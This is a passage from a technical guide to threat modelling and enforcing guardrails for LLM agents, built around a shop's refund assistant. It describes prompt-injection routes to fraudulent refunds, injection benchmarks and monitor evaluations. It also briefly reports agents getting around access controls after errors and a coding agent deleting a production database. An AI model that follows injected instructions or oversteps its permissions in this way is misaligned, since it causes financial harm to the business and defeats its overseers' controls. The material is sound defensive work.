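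The weighting matters most for prompt injection, which practitioners rank first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to Invicti.

The explanation is plausible, since good defences can keep incidents rare and still be necessary. However, it's hard to reconcile with another claim from OWASP. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims could be true if most of the protection came from limits around the model, such as restricted permissions. But those limits reduce the damage from an injection without preventing it, so one would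 still expect many injections that did little harm.

The low count could have other causes:

- Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use. If someone misled the shop's own assistant, the shop would have little reason to submit an entry.
- Prompt injection is a method, whereas several other entries describe results. An email that tricks the assistant into revealing an address could count as sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, particularly if the report describes only the outcome.
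- Victims may not notice. A fraudulent refund looks much like a legitimate one in the accounts, and the shop would need a log of the model's full input to find the injected text.
- Attackers may have easier methods. If a polite lie about a broken jug gets a refund, nobody needs to hide instructions in an email.

If the main cause is that attackers have easier methods, prompt injection deserves a lower rank for applications like the shop's. The other causes would mean that the data understate the problem. The count alone doesn't show which cause is the main one, but companies could learn more from their own logs. Many blocked attempts would support OWASP's explanation, while few attempts of any kind would suggest that attackers prefer other methods.

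Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Invicti reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while it was near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. The sources may explain part of the gap, because customers can easily recognise and publicise a wrong answer but rarely see an injection. OWASP attributes the gap to practitioners underestimating how often a wrong answer now leads to a wrong action. The shop should take this seriously, because its developers will probably spend more time discussing hidden instructions than the invented returns policy, even though the policy needs no attacker and could affect every customer who asks about returns.

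### MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's entries are broad, so a team that needs to know how an attack would proceed can use MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as gaining access or extracting data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and Shostack notes that most of the tactics and many of the techniques overlap.

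The shop could use ATLAS to break "prompt injection" into a sequence of events. A stranger might first ask the assistant innocent questions to learn what it can do, then try different wordings until one works, and finally use that wording to request refunds. The shop has a different chance to detect the attack at each stage. For example, a burst of odd questions about the assistant's tools might appear in the logs before the shop loses any money.

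Shostack rates ATLAS as hard to learn and hard to use, so it probably suits a security specialist better than the shop's developers. It catalogues what attackers do, so it offers little help with honest mistakes. SC Media says OWASP has mapped its ten risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks, so developers can start with OWASP's list and consult ATLAS only for the risks they want to examine closely.

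### An attack tree for one refund

OWASP's ranking describes LLM applications in general, so the shop still has to rank its own threats. An attack tree can help. It has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it on the branches below. At some points the attacker needs every step to succeed, and at others any one of several alternatives is enough.

Suppose that a stranger wants a refund for somebody else's order, paid into his own bank account. The developers guess how likely each step is to succeed in a single attempt:

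- The assistant's software accepts the stranger as the customer: 20%
- The model requests the refund: 62%, by either of two methods
  - A plausible lie about a broken item persuades it: 60%
  - An injected instruction steers it: 5%
- The refund service pays the stranger's bank account: 10%, because it emails the customer to confirm new bank details

The stranger can put both the lie and the injected instruction in the same email. Both fail with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so at least one works with probability 0.62. All three main steps must succeed, so the chance of a refund per attempt is 0.20 × 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.0124, about 1.2%, or roughly 12 refunds from 1,000 attempts.

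This figure isn't very reliable, because the developers guessed every number that went into it. The tree is more useful for seeing how the figure changes when one guess is wrong.

| Changed assumption | Chance of a refund per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24% |
| A perfect filter stops every injected instruction | 1.20% |
| Injected instructions work half of the time | 1.60% |
| Plausible lies work half as often | 0.67% |
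| The refund service accepts the new bank account half of the time | 6.20% |
| The refund service pays any account the model names | 12.40% |
| The refund service pays only the original card | 0% |

The assumption about bank accounts largely determines the result. The stranger's chance could be zero or ten times the first estimate, depending on how the refund service works. The developers can settle this by looking up how their own software handles a change of bank details. A perfect injection filter would reduce the shop's expected losses from this attack by only about 3%, because the stranger can lie instead of injecting anything.

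The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose that in 2% of attempts the stranger has taken over the customer's mailbox. He can then get past both checks, because he can pass as the customer and answer the email that asks her to confirm the new bank details. The chance of success becomes 0.02 × 0.62 + 0.98 × 0.0124, or about 2.5%, twice the original estimate. The shop could confirm the change by text message instead, so that a stolen mailbox would no longer be enough.

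The choice of goal also matters. A real customer who lies about a broken jug doesn't have to impersonate anyone or change bank details. By the same guesses, a hundred such customers would obtain 62 undeserved refunds, about five times as many as a thousand strangers. If the developers had drawn only the tree for strangers, they would have analysed only the smaller loss. They should ask who would plausibly want each outcome before estimating probabilities.

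### DREAD scores

Drawing a tree for every threat takes time, so some teams give each threat a score instead. With DREAD, a method associated with Microsoft, a team rates each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds or averages the five ratings.

Critics object that the ratings are arbitrary. Suppose one of the shop's developers rates the injected refund 3, 4, 8, 1 and 9, an average of 5.0, and the leaked address 8, 3, 3, 2 and 5, an average of 4.2. A colleague gives the same ratings, except that she thinks the injection is harder to exploit (5 instead of 8) and the leak is slightly more damaging (9 instead of 8) and slightly easier to exploit (4 instead of 3). Her averages are 4.4 and 4.6, so the leak now ranks first. Neither developer has made an error, because the method doesn't define the difference between a 5 and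 an 8.

Averaging can also give a leak that would ruin the shop a moderate score if attackers are unlikely to discover it, and discoverability is the rating people know least about.

Reproducibility is especially hard to rate for language models. If an injected email works one time in ten, a developer might consider it unreliable and give it a low rating. But a stranger can easily send twenty emails, and the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The number of attempts the shop allows can therefore matter as much as the success rate of each.

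Discussing DREAD ratings can still be useful, because developers who disagree about a rating often discover that they had different attacks in mind. But the average scores are a poor basis for deciding which threat to fix.

### A risk score for whole attack paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi tried to make scoring less arbitrary. They rejected DREAD because it has no standard scoring and few links to known vulnerabilities. Instead, they used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10, and combined it with attack trees to score complete attack paths through an LLM application.

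They began with three goals for an attacker of their healthcare assistant: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and making the records unavailable. They divided each path to a goal into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. For each step, they chose a similar vulnerability from public databases and reused its published ratings. They then calculated how easy the step is to exploit:

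Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a few permitted values. An attack gets the maximum score if it works over the network, has no special requirements, needs no account and doesn't depend on a user's mistake. That score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score falls to 2.84.

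To combine steps, they assume an attacker with several alternatives takes the easiest, so they use the highest score. If the attacker needs every step, they use the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the whole path. They also adjust the execution step to reflect its preconditions. If most ways to gain a foothold are simple, they treat the attack that follows as simple too.

Their worked case is a prompt injection that changes medical advice. The attacker has five ways to reach the prompt:

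- infecting a user's computer (3.89)
- hijacking a user's account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting a web session (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The easiest scores 3.89, and four of the five are simple, so the injection itself also scores 3.89, and therefore so does the path. Nagaraja and Bahsi add 3.60 for the impact of altered medical advice and round the total up to 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

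They then recalculated the score with different defences. Securing just one foothold achieved little, because the attacker could use another. Guardrails on the prompt reduced the path's exploitability to 2.22, and securing all five footholds reduced it to 1.62. Combining both measures and adding human approval for important actions left the score at 1.62.

Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage of the method, because it helps a team avoid duplicating protection. They still recommend human approval as a last resort. But the lack of improvement arises because they count only the hardest step. In the refund tree, the stranger had to get past every barrier, so each one added lowered his chances. If a hospital can stop half of all attackers at the login page and half of the rest at an approval step, it is safer with both than with either alone.

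The same method gives a different result for the shop. Anyone can email the assistant, so an attacker needs no foothold, and the precondition effectively stays at 3.89 whatever the shop does. The path's score then depends entirely on the execution step. Guardrails would reduce it to 2.22. Staff approval, which made no difference to the hospital's score, would reduce it further to 1.62, the shop's lowest score.

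The scores are also too coarse to show how well a guardrail works. In the method, a guardrail changes the attack's complexity from low to high, so a filter that stops 30% of injections would lower the score as much as one that stops 99%. Marking off the customer's text with delimiters, which is in the lowest of the method's four cost levels, lowers the score as much as filters that cost more, even though delimiters don't form a reliable boundary. Logs and later reviews don't lower the score at all, because they don't make an attack harder to carry out. The shop's Friday review of refunds would leave the score unchanged, though it might uncover a fraud before it had gone on for months.

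When simple and difficult footholds are equally common, Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the subsequent attack as difficult. They call this rule conservative, but it lowers the risk score, so a cautious team would treat the attack as simple.

Many of the untreated paths scored about 7.5, including attacks that had little in common. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they gave each goal a high impact of a single kind, and that most of the paths start from the internet and need no account. They argue that identical scores don't mean identical risks, and that the trees still show where the weaknesses are. This is reasonable, but the scores hardly help a team decide which threat to address first. The scores are more useful for comparing defences against one attack, as long as the team remembers that they reflect little of a guardrail's quality.

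The shop probably needs something simpler. For each threat, its developers could write down the largest plausible loss, who could cause it and how often that person could try. They could then draw trees only for the few threats where a tree would change what they build. For the refund, a short discussion of bank accounts would have been more useful than any of the scores.

### How many threats these methods find

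There is limited evidence on how much a finished threat list misses. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) examined 57 master's students who applied STRIDE. Few of the threats they listed were wrong, but they overlooked many valid ones. A list produced with STRIDE may be mostly correct and still be seriously incomplete. The participants were students, and no group used another method, so the study doesn't show whether a different technique would have found more.

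No controlled study appears to have measured how many threats people find in an LLM application using STRIDE, PHANTOM-B or OWASP's list. Shostack's white paper contains no such test, and Nagaraja and Bahsi applied their method to a single system, with no independent list of threats to check theirs against. The nearest evidence is the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in which even the better methods covered only four of OWASP's ten categories. However, that comparison measures agreement with OWASP, whose voters ranked misinformation low, and misinformation turned out to be common in the incident data.

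A better study would give several teams the same LLM application, assign each a different method, and compare the threats they list with those specialists had found over a much longer period. It would need to count accidental failures as well as attacks, since the methods differ most in how they treat accidental failures.

Meanwhile, the shop can borrow a technique that biologists use to count animals and estimate roughly how many threats it has missed. Two developers list threats separately and then compare. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the developers work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If they both use the same checklist, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Two developers using only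 STRIDE might agree almost perfectly, and neither would have thought of the invented returns policy. It would be better for one to use STRIDE and the other PHANTOM-B, after both have read a week of real emails.

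## Writing requirements and deciding what will enforce them

A team that has ranked its threats should write requirements before it chooses any controls. Teams in a hurry often skip this step and buy a filter as soon as they hear of a threat, so they have no standard for choosing the filter or for checking later whether it does what they wanted.

The shop's developers turn five of their threats into requirements:

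| | Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A reply contains another customer's address | The assistant discloses only the signed-in customer's orders |
| R2 | A lie or an injected instruction brings about a large refund | Refunds above 100 euros need a staff member's approval |
| R3 | The model tells a customer she would win in court, and she relies on it | The assistant gives no legal advice |
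| R4 | A hidden instruction in a forwarded email makes the model request a refund | Text in emails and retrieved pages cannot trigger an action |
| R5 | The log shows a refund but not the text that led to it | Staff can attribute and replay every refund |

R1 is harder to apply than it looks, because customers who email the shop haven't signed in and a sender's address is easy to forge. The shop could answer general questions by email and put anything about an order behind a link to the customer's account page. So R1 changes the assistant's design before anyone has chosen a guardrail.

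R4 is too broad, because customers ask for refunds by email. The developers probably mean that such text can contain a refund request but can't authorise a refund. They could reword R4 to say that the assistant may request a refund only after the signed-in customer has confirmed it on her account page, and that the order and the bank card must come from the shop's own records. At worst, a hidden instruction could then produce a proposal that the customer would see and could decline.

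### Rewriting a requirement as a tuple

Many companies start from a standard that is much more general than a list of threats, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that nobody can compile such standards directly into guardrails. The standards set out goals and responsibilities but define no actions or conditions, so an organisation can comply with one while its agent has no meaningful controls at run time.

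Koch, an independent researcher, proposes a method with five steps. The team extracts the objective from the standard or policy, rewrites it in a fixed form, judges whether software can enforce it at run time, assigns it to a layer of the system, and names the evidence and the owner. The fixed form is a tuple of seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For R2, the developers might fill it in like this:

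| Part | Meaning | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The assistant, for a signed-in customer, through an account that can only request refunds |
| x | Class of action | Requesting a refund |
| r | Protected resource or effect | The shop's money, paid out against one order |
| φ | Precondition or context | This refund and all earlier refunds on the order add up to more than 100 euros, and no member of staff has approved this refund |
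| δ | Decision | Escalate: the refund service holds the request until a member of staff approves or rejects it |
| ε | Evidence | A log entry with the order, amount, card, customer's email, model's request, approver's name and time |
| o | Accountable owner | The head of customer service |

The decision can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action.

The original sentence did not mention earlier refunds, so a customer could get 240 euros back in three refunds of 80 euros without staff seeing any of them. The tuple also shows that R2 covers only refunds. If the assistant ever gained a tool for vouchers, it could issue one for 150 euros without approval.

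None of the form's seven parts covers what happens when the check cannot run. For example, if the refund service loses its connection to the order records, it can't add up earlier refunds. The developers should write down that the service holds every request until the connection returns, since otherwise a programmer will decide what it does without knowing that the choice matters.

### Which requirements suit a check at run time

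Koch judges a requirement by six criteria. R2 meets nearly all of them, while R3 gives mixed results.

| Criterion | Favours a run-time check when | R2: approval of large refunds | R3: no legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Yes, because the money leaves at once | Yes, because the customer has the advice in writing |
| Observability | Software can see what it needs beforehand | Yes | Partly: it sees the reply, but little of the customer's situation |
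| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | Yes | No |
| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Fairly | Yes, once she has acted on the advice |
| Evidence | The log shows clearly what happened and who was responsible | Yes | No, because two lawyers might disagree |

Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights, so the table doesn't settle R3. His text adds a useful condition that the table lacks, which is that people must be able to tolerate the intervention in daily work. A rule that staff approve every refund of 5 euros would meet all six criteria but give staff more requests than they could handle.

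He then assigns each requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer sets out the intent, the thresholds and the owner. The design-time layer covers permissions and the choice of tools, and the runtime layer covers checks and approval gates. The assurance layer consists of logs, audits and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default, whichever layer they arise in.

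His worked case is an agent that compares suppliers and drafts purchase orders for a company:

| Requirement | Suitability for run time | Where Koch places it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval | High | An approval gate at run time |
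| The agent accesses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and authorisation of each tool at run time |
| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | The design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Staff can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Logging at run time, with storage and replay afterwards |

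The approval limit and the replay requirement are almost the same as R2 and R5. A language model may answer the same input differently next time, so for replay the shop should store what the model wrote and rerun only the ordinary code that acted on it.

Koch points out that run-time checks work best when the design has already limited what the agent can do. For R1, for example, the shop's look-up tool could take the customer's identity from her login session and return only her orders. This would be much safer than letting the model look up any order and having a filter search each reply for other people's details, because the model can't reveal an address it never received.

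Koch proposes the method but leaves its validation to future work. Nobody has shown that two teams using his criteria would put the same requirement in the same layer. Even so, a team that spent just an hour filling in tuples would probably have found the split refunds.

### Strict rules that depend on asking nicely

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) classifies rules by whether their definition is strict or fuzzy and whether their enforcement is hard or soft. A list of forbidden words is a strict rule that software can enforce deterministically. "Prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy rule, which a trained classifier enforces with some rate of error. Baracaldo considers it suitable to pair strict rules with hard enforcement and fuzzy rules with soft enforcement, and thinks some applications should use both pairings.

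She criticises the use of soft enforcement alone for strict rules when hard enforcement is available. She calls enforcing such a rule through a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developers can only hope that the model complies. The approach is appealing because a developer can try to enforce any rule this way in a minute, and the attempt looks the same whether or not it works. She attributes a coding agent's deletion of a production database to this mistake.

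Such failures can happen without an attacker. Baracaldo cites a study of agents that met ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with simulated errors, the agents then did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. She also warns against using a model to guard itself, since whatever misled it once may mislead it again.

She has no objection to prompts that describe the rules as guidance, and there is good evidence for combining such prompts with enforcement outside the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that sits outside the model and checks each action against formal rules before it takes effect. The researchers tested three models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. Every agent had the company's full policy in its prompt,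 and half the trials also used the monitor.

With the monitor, the average share of completed tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The change for the airline varied by model: GPT-5.2's completion rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly. The monitor blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline trials, even though the agents had been given the policy. The agents still completed the task in 52 of those 68 trials, partly because the monitor explained each refusal and let them try again. A prompt rule therefore guides most of an agent's actions, and the monitor handles the cases where the rule isn't enough.

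### Rules that allow only soft enforcement

Some rules have no strict definition to enforce. Baracaldo's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers can reduce it by adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs, but no method offers a guarantee. She argues that developers should still use soft methods, because sycophantic conversations have contributed to serious harm. A polite tone and R3 are more ordinary examples of rules without a strict definition.

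Making a fuzzy rule strict so that software can enforce it can change what the rule means. The shop could block every reply that contains "sue", "lawyer" or "court", but this would block answers about court shoes and let through "the manufacturer would certainly have to pay you". The filter would be strictly enforced, but it would no longer be enforcing R3. To catch this problem, Koch suggests asking whether a control preserves the meaning of its objective or has narrowed it into a misleading heuristic.

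The shop's requirements fall in different places on Baracaldo's axes:

| | Definition | Enforcement | Control | What remains soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Strict, once the shop has defined "signed in" | Hard | The look-up tool takes the customer's identity from her session | Personal details that other people typed into her order |
| R2 | Strict | Hard | The refund service holds large refunds | The judgement of the person who approves them |
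| R3 | Fuzzy | Soft | A second model judges each reply, and doubtful ones go to staff | Nearly everything |
| R4 | Fuzzy at first, strict after rewording | Hard | The customer confirms the refund, and the shop's records supply the order and card | Whether the proposal describes the refund honestly |
| R5 | Strict | Hard | The refund service pays only after it has written the log entry | Any explanation of why the model asked |

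R3 has a further difficulty because no output filter can meet certain "never" requirements exactly. The next section explains the proof.

The two axes don't cover where the facts come from, which also matters. Code could enforce "Refund only items that arrived broken" without exception, but the only evidence that an item arrived broken may be the customer's email. Several of the airline's rules had this weakness. For example, the monitor denied checked baggage unless the customer had asked for it, and it had to infer from the conversation whether she had. R2 is more reliable because both the amount and the approval come from the shop's own systems.

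Baracaldo also recommends an older design from computer security, in which one component intercepts each action, another decides whether to permit it, and a separate store holds the policies. The shop could then lower the limit in R2 from 100 to 80 euros without changing the assistant's code. The store also makes it easier to spot rules that conflict. Suppose someone reports that a gift she received arrived broken. R1 forbids the assistant to discuss the order with her because another person placed it, but the returns policy may entitle her to a replacement. Hospitals write explicit exceptions for such conflicts, so that an emergency doctor can open a chart she normally couldn't. A person likewise needs to decide which of the shop's rules applies, because a model with both in its prompt won't consistently follow the same one.

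### Translating written policy into formal rules

A developer can code five requirements by hand, but a policy manual with hundreds of clauses is too long for that. Several groups have therefore used language models to translate written policy into rules that software can check.

FORGE uses Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. In this notation, R2 might become:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), TotalAbove100(a), not Approved(a).
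```

This means the monitor denies action *a* if it is a refund, the order's refunds total more than 100 euros, and nobody has approved it. When one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial wins. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect, provided the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts. The guarantee applies to the formal rules, so it offers little protection if the translation into those rules is wrong.

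Simply asking a model for the translation tends to fail in predictable ways. *PolicyKG* (2026), which describes a system for translating institutional policies, lists three:

- The model invents names for data fields that don't exist. A rule about "refund_total" never applies if the shop's software calls the field "amount", and nothing reports an error.
- It blurs the difference between what people must do, may do and must not do.
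- It chooses different names each time it runs, so nobody can reproduce the result.

A rule that compiles may still have any of these faults. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent translated 607 policies into rules for an operating-system monitor. All of them compiled within two attempts, at about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated 11 dollars for a rule written by an engineer. Producing rules now costs almost nothing, and the expensive part is checking whether they express the intended policy. Language models cross-checked all the policies, and people reviewed 100 of them.

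Palumbo and colleagues divide this problem into two obligations. Coverage means that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule representing it. Faithfulness means that each rule is justified by the text it is meant to encode. A translation of the shop's policy that omitted R5 would lack coverage, and one that required approval for every refund would be unfaithful to R2.

One procedure starts by splitting the policy into numbered clauses, each with a single condition. Every rule must cite the clause it came from, so software can list any clause without a rule and any rule without a clause. This catches omissions, but not rules that cite the right clause and misstate it.

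To find such errors, a model translates each rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original text, then compares its description with the clause. If it read the clause first, it might interpret an ambiguous rule charitably. If a translator had written R2 with "below" instead of "above", the back-translation would require approval for refunds under 100 euros, and the mismatch would be obvious. The check is also quick. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applies back-translation to access rules from 714 policy sentences and reports that checking 1,148 rules took about three minutes.

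Palumbo and colleagues add two checks against recorded behaviour. In the first, they look for wrong assumptions about the data, such as which messages really come from the customer. In the second, they record the agent working without enforcement and ask a language model to judge each action by the written policy. They then revise the formal rules until the results match the model's judgements, except where someone decides the model was wrong.

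### How good the translations were

They ran this procedure five times on the airline's policy and tested each translation on three tasks the procedure had not used, with five trials per task. The translations succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, compared with 100% for handwritten rules. Two of the five also reached 100%, and the worst reached 66.7%. An earlier version of the procedure averaged 85.3%.

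Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, in which the rules blocked a cancellation that the airline's policy allowed. The policy gives several independent grounds for cancelling. One is travel insurance, which applies only if the customer has a covered reason, such as illness. Some translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, and some also required the customer's most recent message to confirm it.

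All five translations had matched the judge's verdict on every recorded action. But the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge labelled all three as violations, so a rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched those verdicts too. The shop could easily have the same problem if it checked its refund rules only against fraudulent claims. For each rule, it needs at least one case the rule should permit and one it should block.

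The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so both could misread a clause in the same way and their outputs would still match. The scores are a poor measure of whether rules are too lenient, because the benchmark mainly rewards the right final result. In 17 of the retail trials without the monitor, agents violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

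The averages are rough because they come from only three test tasks, but they support having a model draft the rules and a person who knows the policy read each one. The person's check matters most for rules that join several conditions, because the serious mistake for the airline was turning an "or" into an "and".

### Splitting a fuzzy rule into smaller questions

Datalog suits R2 because the software already has the amount and the approval as data. For a rule about the meaning of a text, a model has to supply the facts. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) keep the model's part as small as they can in *PolicyGuard*. Their system turns a company's policy into logical rules and a set of true-or-false questions. A model answers each question from the document, and ordinary logic derives the verdict from the answers.

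Researchers at Fujitsu tested PolicyGuard on non-disclosure agreements. They checked five contracts against 95 guidelines from one company's manual, for a total of 475 decisions. Calling everything compliant would have been right 86.5% of the time, so accuracy alone would be misleading. They preferred the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were real violations with the share of real violations that were flagged. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, compared with 42.9 for the best of four ways of prompting the same model directly.

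The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. With direct prompting, half or more of the flags were usually wrong. PolicyGuard was also more consistent. Across ten runs of every decision, the share it got right every time was 1.3 percentage points below its single-run accuracy, compared with roughly 7 to 9 points for direct prompting.

PolicyGuard reviews contracts at leisure and isn't a guardrail, and one company's manual is a narrow test. But the shop could borrow the idea for R3 by having a model answer three questions about each sentence of a draft reply:

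- Does it apply the law to this customer's situation?
- Does it recommend a legal step or predict the result of one?
- Does it only repeat the shop's published terms?

Code would hold the reply for staff if, for any sentence, the model answered yes to either of the first two questions and no to the third. Every answer would still be a model's judgement, so enforcement would remain soft. But when the check went wrong, the developers could see from the log which question had caused the error and reword it without changing the others.

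*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for writing such rules, in which policy writers must list what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. For R3, the first list might include an opinion on whether the customer has a legal claim. The second might include the published returns terms and the address of a consumer advice service. The second list is valuable because a rule written only as a prohibition doesn't specify what a strict filter should allow. Other fields specify how the assistant should respond, for example by refusing or by passing the conversation to a person, and which error code the software should record.

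People who don't write code could use the format. In one trial, five specialists revised 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with real authority approved or rejected the results, which left 80. In another, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups ignored the fields for the response and the error code, which Baracaldo and colleagues think developers can fill in later. That seems right for the error code, but the shop's head of customer service should decide whether a worried customer gets a refusal or is passed to a person, because that is a business decision.

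The tools enforce a policy by passing it to a guard model, which is another soft control. The trials tested whether people could write policies in the format, so they don't show how often the guard model applies those policies correctly.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

OWASP's advice to limit what a misled model can do applies least privilege, the old security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its task.

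Some of these limits cause the shop little trouble. The developers can block the refund account from changing bank details, because the assistant never needs to do that, and block refunds on orders more than a few months old, because few customers ask for them. Paying refunds only to the original card causes a little more trouble, because staff will have to help customers whose cards have expired.

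Broader limits can have significant drawbacks, as Palumbo and colleagues found with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The table compares four defences, all of which also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
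|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses in advance which tools the task needs | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules trace each action and its details to the user or trusted records | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The last defence is close to R4 as the developers first wrote it, and the one above it resembles the reworded version. With the stricter rule, the agent completed 293 fewer of every 1,000 ordinary tasks than with the tracing rules, while about 3 more of every 1,000 attacks were stopped. That advantage disappeared when Palumbo and colleagues discounted attacks whose actions the monitor had blocked, which left attack success rates of 0.2% for the tracing rules and 0.3% for the stricter rule. In all the remaining attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which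 no check on tool calls would catch. For the same reason, R2 and R4 do nothing to enforce R3.

The agent in this test used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current model might complete more tasks and resist more attacks. The rules also had to suit many kinds of work. The monitor raised the average completion rate on the airline and retail tasks, where the rules came from each company's own policy. Enforcement seems to reduce task completion more when a rule is a blanket precaution than when it describes what the business already wanted.

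An approval step takes staff time. Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a week, 40 of them above 100 euros, and a careful check takes three minutes. R2 then takes two hours a week. If the shop lowered the limit to 20 euros and 300 refunds needed approval, the checks would take 15 hours, and staff would soon be approving refunds without reading the requests. A higher limit is probably safer if it lets staff check each request carefully.

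Each approval must also apply to only one refund. Under the airline's rules, a customer's confirmation could come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and didn't have to refer to the same reservation, so a "yes" to one change might have authorised another. The retail rules tied an earlier confirmation to the specific order. The shop's refund service should record the order, amount and card that the member of staff saw, and request approval again if any of them changes.

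R2 leaves smaller refunds to the assistant. An attacker who found a wording that worked could use it on 500 orders at 99 euros each and take 49,500 euros before the Friday review. The developers could limit the loss by having the refund service stop automatic payments once they reach 2,000 euros in a day. Honest customers would then have to wait for a member of staff when there were many genuine claims, such as the day after a lorry-load of jugs arrived broken. The head of customer service has to decide whether that delay is acceptable, and to accept in her own name the 2,000 euros a day that the shop could still lose.

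## Requirements that no output filter can meet exactly

R3 forbids the shop's assistant from giving legal advice, and the shop plans to enforce it with a second model that judges each reply. The judge will sometimes be wrong. For some requirements, improving the judge cannot eliminate the errors, because no filter that inspects text can block everything forbidden and let through everything permitted. A short proof shows this, but it covers fewer requirements than it may seem to.

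### Generators, policies and guards

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reduce an LLM application to three parts:

- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into a text. It is full if it can produce every finite string of characters, given the right prompt and choices.
- A policy is a set of forbidden texts. Every other text is permitted.
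- A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict, either block or pass. It may itself be a language model.

A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. Either soundness or permissiveness is easy to achieve alone, because a guard that blocks every output is sound and one that blocks nothing is permissive.

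By their Theorem 1, a full generator can have an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A sound guard then blocks infinitely many permitted texts, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

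Half of the proof is immediate, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. The other half turns an exact guard into a program that decides the policy:

1. Take any text. Because the generator is full, some prompt and some random choices produce it.
2. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and choices, in a fixed order, until the text appears. This search always ends.
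3. Give the guard the text and the prompt that produced it. An exact guard's verdict is always correct, so these steps decide the policy.

An undecidable policy has no exact guard, and any guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, reversing the guard's verdict on each of those texts would produce an exact guard, which is impossible. If the guard is sound, the mistakes are all false blocks, and if it is permissive, they are all missed violations.

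Amer and colleagues show that a guard that makes random choices also can't be exact, because it is wrong at least half the time on some output. The shop therefore couldn't make a judge exact by asking it several times and taking the majority verdict.

### Banned phrases and programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because a simple program can read a reply once and report whether any phrase on the list appears. The shop could therefore exactly enforce a ban on words such as "sue" and "lawyer", though such a ban is a poor substitute for R3.

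Policies about what a text does when a computer runs it can be undecidable, meaning that no filter can correctly judge every text against them. Suppose the assistant could write small scripts for staff, and the shop forbade any script that issues a refund. This policy is undecidable because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

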